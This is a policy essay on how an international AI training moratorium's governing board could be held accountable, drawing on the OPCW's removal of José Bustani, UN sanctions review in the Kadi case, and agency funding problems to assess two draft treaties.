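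Frequent votes increase the risk of lifting the moratorium too early. Suppose the board votes every year and has a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly lifting it. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one mistake is 64 per cent. If lifting it required two consecutive annual votes in favour, and the errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. The same lobbying or flawed test could easily mislead the board twice, so the second vote should depend on new tests by a different group of experts. If the first vote was right, the second would delay the end of the moratorium by a year.

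## Who holds the board to account?

A board that can cut every country's training limit overnight, or keep a halt in place for decades, will sometimes be wrong, so someone outside it must be able to correct it. The parties are the obvious candidates, since they can elect its members, vote on its budget and appoint auditors. Companies and researchers need a way to contest decisions that ban their work. The public can punish a government for supporting a bad decision, but only if people learn what the board decided and why.

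The ISIA draft gives the parties most of these tools through its plenary. The coalition draft has no plenary, so the two council members answer only to each other and to their own governments.

States without a seat have occasionally challenged a board in court. In 1959 members of the UN's new maritime organisation left Liberia and Panama off its safety committee, although its convention reserved at least eight of the 14 seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The plenary asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion. The judges advised, by nine votes to five, that the committee's membership was unlawful, and the plenary replaced the committee. An AI treaty could let the parties ask for such opinions. However, this one took well over a year, which is too slow for a dispute about the current month's limit.

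### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before his first term ended. By January 2002 the United States wanted him removed.

According to Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money and of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had criticised him. It also objected that he had offered his inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq against members' wishes. An American official said the last straw was his attempt to remove his Australian deputy. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of the inspections planned for that year, which Washington blamed on Bustani and he blamed on "chronic underfunding".

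In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for the resignation of the Director-General, José Bustani, but the motion failed. The United States then requested a special session of the plenary. After seeking consensus for the required 24 hours, the members voted on 22 April to dismiss him with immediate effect (OPCW 2002). According to the Sun Journal, only 113 of the 145 parties were represented, and 15 of those could not vote because they were far behind with their dues.

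| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstaining | If two-thirds of all members must agree | If only yes and no votes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, 41 seats, 21 March | 17 | 5 | 18 | Fails, 28 needed (the actual rule) | Passes, 15 needed |
| Plenary, 145 parties, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Fails, 97 needed | Passes, 37 needed (the actual rule) |

Support was lukewarm both times, and the way of counting abstentions decided the result. A third of the parties were enough to dismiss him.

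Bustani said that Washington wanted "somebody more obedient". The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some governments may have agreed to his removal to save the organisation's finances.

Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, which hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision and therefore beyond review. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected this argument. The judges held that ending an official's term early is an administrative act, whatever the motive, and that officials would be exposed to political pressure if members had "unfettered discretion" to dismiss them. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after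 the official had defended himself before an independent body. The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros. He had not asked for his job back, and by then his successor had held it for about a year.

The judges called the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague, but they did not rule on whether the American complaints were true. Bustani may have been a poor manager, but the case still counts against an open-ended power of recall, because one government had him removed without having to prove anything, and the organisation paid the damages.

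However, *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. Members may reasonably lose confidence in a director-general who has broken no rule. This matters more for AI, because the director-general's emergency power in MIRI's drafts is much greater than any power Bustani had.

### Recall under MIRI's drafts

Article III of each draft sets no grounds for recalling the director-general and requires no hearing. The ISIA draft's two-thirds rule also leaves open whether abstentions count. If a board of 15 split in roughly the same proportions as the OPCW's Council did, six members would vote for dismissal, two would vote against it, and seven would abstain. If only yes and no votes counted, those six could dismiss the director-general.

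A consensus rule protects an official's job but does little for their independence. Under the coalition draft, Bustani would have kept his post because China voted against removing him, but the United States could have vetoed his decisions and would have been paying much more than 22 per cent of his budget.

A better design would make the director-general's powers easy to suspend but the director-general hard to dismiss. A simple majority of the board could suspend the emergency power the same day, which would remove the immediate danger. Dismissal would need the votes of ten of the board's 15 members, published reasons and a hearing before judges the board had not chosen. A single, longer term would also help. Both drafts allow one reappointment, which gives a director-general who wants a second term a reason to please whoever grants it.

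### Who pays for the inspectors?

Parties exercise an ordinary form of control over the board when they vote together to cut a programme, but a large contributor that pays late or not at all gains a power the treaty never gave it.

The IAEA has had this problem for at least a year. In November 2025 its director-general called the agency's cash shortage serious (EU, 2025). By June 2026 it had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid (EU, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget and have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The column, co-written by a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, calls the delays "bullying behaviour",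 though it does not show that either country used them to win a particular decision. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay months late every year without penalty.

Late payments in 2025 forced the OPCW's secretariat to take €3.0 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided doing so again that November (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). Money that arrives too late cannot be spent in the year it was meant for, so the accounts can show a surplus after a year of shortages (OPCW, 2025). *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, October 2026) describes American limits on funding for two agencies that the State Department credits with advancing US national security. If governments delay or limit funding for inspectors they approve of, an AI board should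 expect worse funding problems when its inspectors are unwelcome.

The ISIA draft would derive the agency's dues from the UN's scale. The United States and China pay 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget on that scale, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”* (2026). If they paid a similar share of the agency's costs and both stopped, the agency would still have about 58 per cent of its income, provided everyone else paid on time.

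Under the coalition draft, only council members pay. This spares the agency from chasing nearly 200 governments for money, and spares countries without a vote from funding a body they cannot influence. But if the two powers split the cost equally, either could halve the budget by withholding its share, leaving an inspectorate of 800 people with money for 400. If neither power wanted close inspection, the two could also agree to underfund the agency, and no other party could vote for more.

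Giving every party a vote would not guarantee a generous budget either. For decades the main contributors to UN agencies pressed for budgets that did not keep up with inflation. At 3 per cent inflation, a frozen budget loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. The IAEA made up some of the difference with voluntary contributions, which the Korea Times column warns can give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. The ISIA draft's voluntary fund does not pay for inspections, which should keep donors from choosing what the inspectors look at.

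The treaty could require each party to deposit a year's dues when it joins and suspend its vote after six months of arrears instead of two years. It could also charge the industry directly. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year already pay into the international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. A levy of $25 a year on each of 20 million registered AI chips would raise $500 million. The agency would then benefit if there were more chips, so the plenary should fix the budget first and divide it by the number of chips to set the levy.

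### What can the board publish?

Much of the board's evidence would come from intelligence services or from inside companies, and some of it would also be dangerous to make public. If the board explained exactly why it had banned a training method, it would tell everyone which method works. The coalition draft partly avoids this problem by listing the techniques that developers may use in larger runs, rather than the banned ones. That list would be safe to publish.

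Wasil and colleagues note that the commission that ran START, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, kept its proceedings confidential. This secrecy was tolerable because both parties to the treaty took part in the proceedings and knew what was said. A council of two countries that governs a hundred others could not offer those others the same assurance.

The OPCW is able to share a good deal of information. Its secretariat had asked Syria to safeguard 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The secretariat wrote to the Syrian government the next day and sent the letter to every party a week later. No vote was needed, because a 2013 Council decision obliged the secretariat to share such information. The OPCW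 also published its reports on chemical samples from Ukraine, but in that case Ukraine had requested it.

An AI treaty could copy the automatic duty by requiring the board to tell all parties within a week that inspectors had found a violation or met a refusal. The board would have to state the rule at issue, the strength of the evidence and how each member voted. Code, informants' names and satellite capabilities could stay secret. The OPCW has a standing commission for disputes over confidentiality. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy head described the underlying policy as a balance between demonstrating compliance and protecting governments' legitimate secrets.

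Outsiders also need some assurance that the secret part supports the public part. An inspector-general could provide it, with a right to read every file, a duty to report to the plenary and no part in the decisions under review. Scher and colleagues, for example, require the secretariat to log access to companies' training data, and an inspector-general could find out who had looked at what, and why. India's auditor general audits the IAEA's accounts, according to EU (2026), but a financial audit cannot give this assurance because it would not reveal that a board had ignored a credible tip.

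The inspector-general must not depend on the people under inspection. The UN has had an internal oversight office since 1994. Its head serves a single five-year term, and the secretary-general can dismiss them only for cause and with the General Assembly's approval. American inspectors-general have less protection in practice. In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. For an AI board, the plenary should appoint the inspector-general. Under the coalition draft, the review conference would have to do so, and it would first need the power to make decisions.

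Delayed publication would add another check. The committee that sets American interest rates publishes minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. An AI board could do the same, so its members would know their reasons would become public while many of them were still in politics. Most diplomatic secrets will be harmless after five years, but a forbidden training method stays dangerous for as long as the halt lasts. The board should therefore need the inspector-general's permission for each passage it wants to withhold longer. Governments might still refuse to show the inspector-general their best intelligence, in which case the inspector-general could report only that the board had acted on evidence nobody else had checked.

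### Review for a company or researcher

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence, and no UN body would hear him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European regulation that applied the freeze to him, because the EU had given him neither the evidence nor a hearing. The judges reviewed only the European law that carried out the Security Council's decision, not the decision itself. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and kept the freeze. In 2013 the court ruled for him again, because none of the accusations was supported by evidence. The UN had removed him from the list in 2012, after 11 years.

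The Security Council had meanwhile created an ombudsperson, in 2009, to review requests from people on the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the name or one of them takes the case to the full Council. This default is powerful, but governments do not have to show the ombudsperson their secret evidence, and the person concerned may never learn what it is. The third ombudsperson, a Swiss judge, resigned in 2021 and criticised the office's lack of institutional independence.

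A company under an AI moratorium could be in much the same position as Kadi. Under Article IV of the coalition draft, the secretariat can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if it sees "worrisome" capabilities, until it decides they are safe. Article II also presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to destroy humanity. That presumption would apply even to a laboratory that had miscounted its operations, and the laboratory should at least have a chance to rebut it.

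If the treaty offers no review, companies will go to national courts. Scher and colleagues expect that the American government might take control of chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation. A court could then award companies money without lifting the ban. But a court could also strike down the ban, as European judges did with the freeze on Kadi's assets, and leave its government in breach of the treaty. Supporters of a strict moratorium therefore have their own reason to want a fair review procedure in the treaty.

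Such a procedure could give a reviewer with security clearance access to the whole file and let a cleared lawyer argue the company's side. The ban would stay in force meanwhile, so the review must be quick. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a 60-day review would last about eight times as long as the work in dispute. Thirty days seems a reasonable maximum.

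For runs below the prohibited level, the board could copy the ombudsperson's default, so that a reviewer's ruling for the company would take effect unless ten of the 15 members voted against it. On a council of two, a refusal would stand only if both the United States and China upheld it, so neither could use its inspector to hold back a foreign competitor. Above the prohibited level, wrongly allowing a run could do far more harm than wrongly refusing one, so the reviewer should be able to order a fresh decision or compensation, but not approve the run.

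Researchers face a more personal risk, because the secretariat may keep files on where they work. Governments have used Interpol's notices to pursue dissidents abroad. Anyone can ask an independent commission to delete Interpol's file on them, and the commission's decisions have been binding on Interpol since 2017. Researchers should have the same right over files that an AI agency keeps on them.

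### Would the board hold too much power?

Some people who fear superintelligence also worry about the power of the body that would prevent it. Under the coalition draft, every party must give the secretariat a register of its large chip clusters, including serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Parties must also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Whoever controlled the secretariat would therefore know where most of the world's AI hardware was and could block its transfer.

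The exemptions are more worrying than the register. The secretariat may authorise training above the prohibited level for activities that the director-general considers safe, unless the council vetoes it. The veto protects each of the two powers from the other, but it would not stop them from agreeing to approve large runs for themselves and refuse them to everyone else.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is much more dangerous. On that course, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would prevent that and give governments time to build better institutions. They add that the United States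 already conducts extensive surveillance, controls sensitive exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

The reply is persuasive for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. It is weaker for anyone who expects progress to stall, or many rival developers to build similar systems, because then the moratorium would create a concentration of power that might not otherwise arise. The comparison also shows only that this plan is better than none. The ISIA draft would impose much the same limits with an elected majority on its board, so a halt does not require giving two governments this much control. Scher and colleagues list multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as safeguards against abuse at home, but the council they propose has two members and chooses which other parties may see its sensitive information.

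The fear is exaggerated in one respect, because the agency would not own the chips, which would remain on the parties' territory, and would have no police to seize them. If it tried to rule the world, the parties would lock out its inspectors within a day. Abuse by a government at home is more likely. It could use its treaty duties as an excuse to watch its own scientists, or to take computers from a newspaper or an opposition party. An international reviewer could delete the agency's file on a person targeted this way but could do little about the government's file.

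The parties could limit the danger from the exemptions by requiring 11 of the board's 15 members to approve any run above the prohibited level, and by publishing each run's purpose, size and owner before it starts. A secret exemption would then be a violation even if both great powers had approved it.
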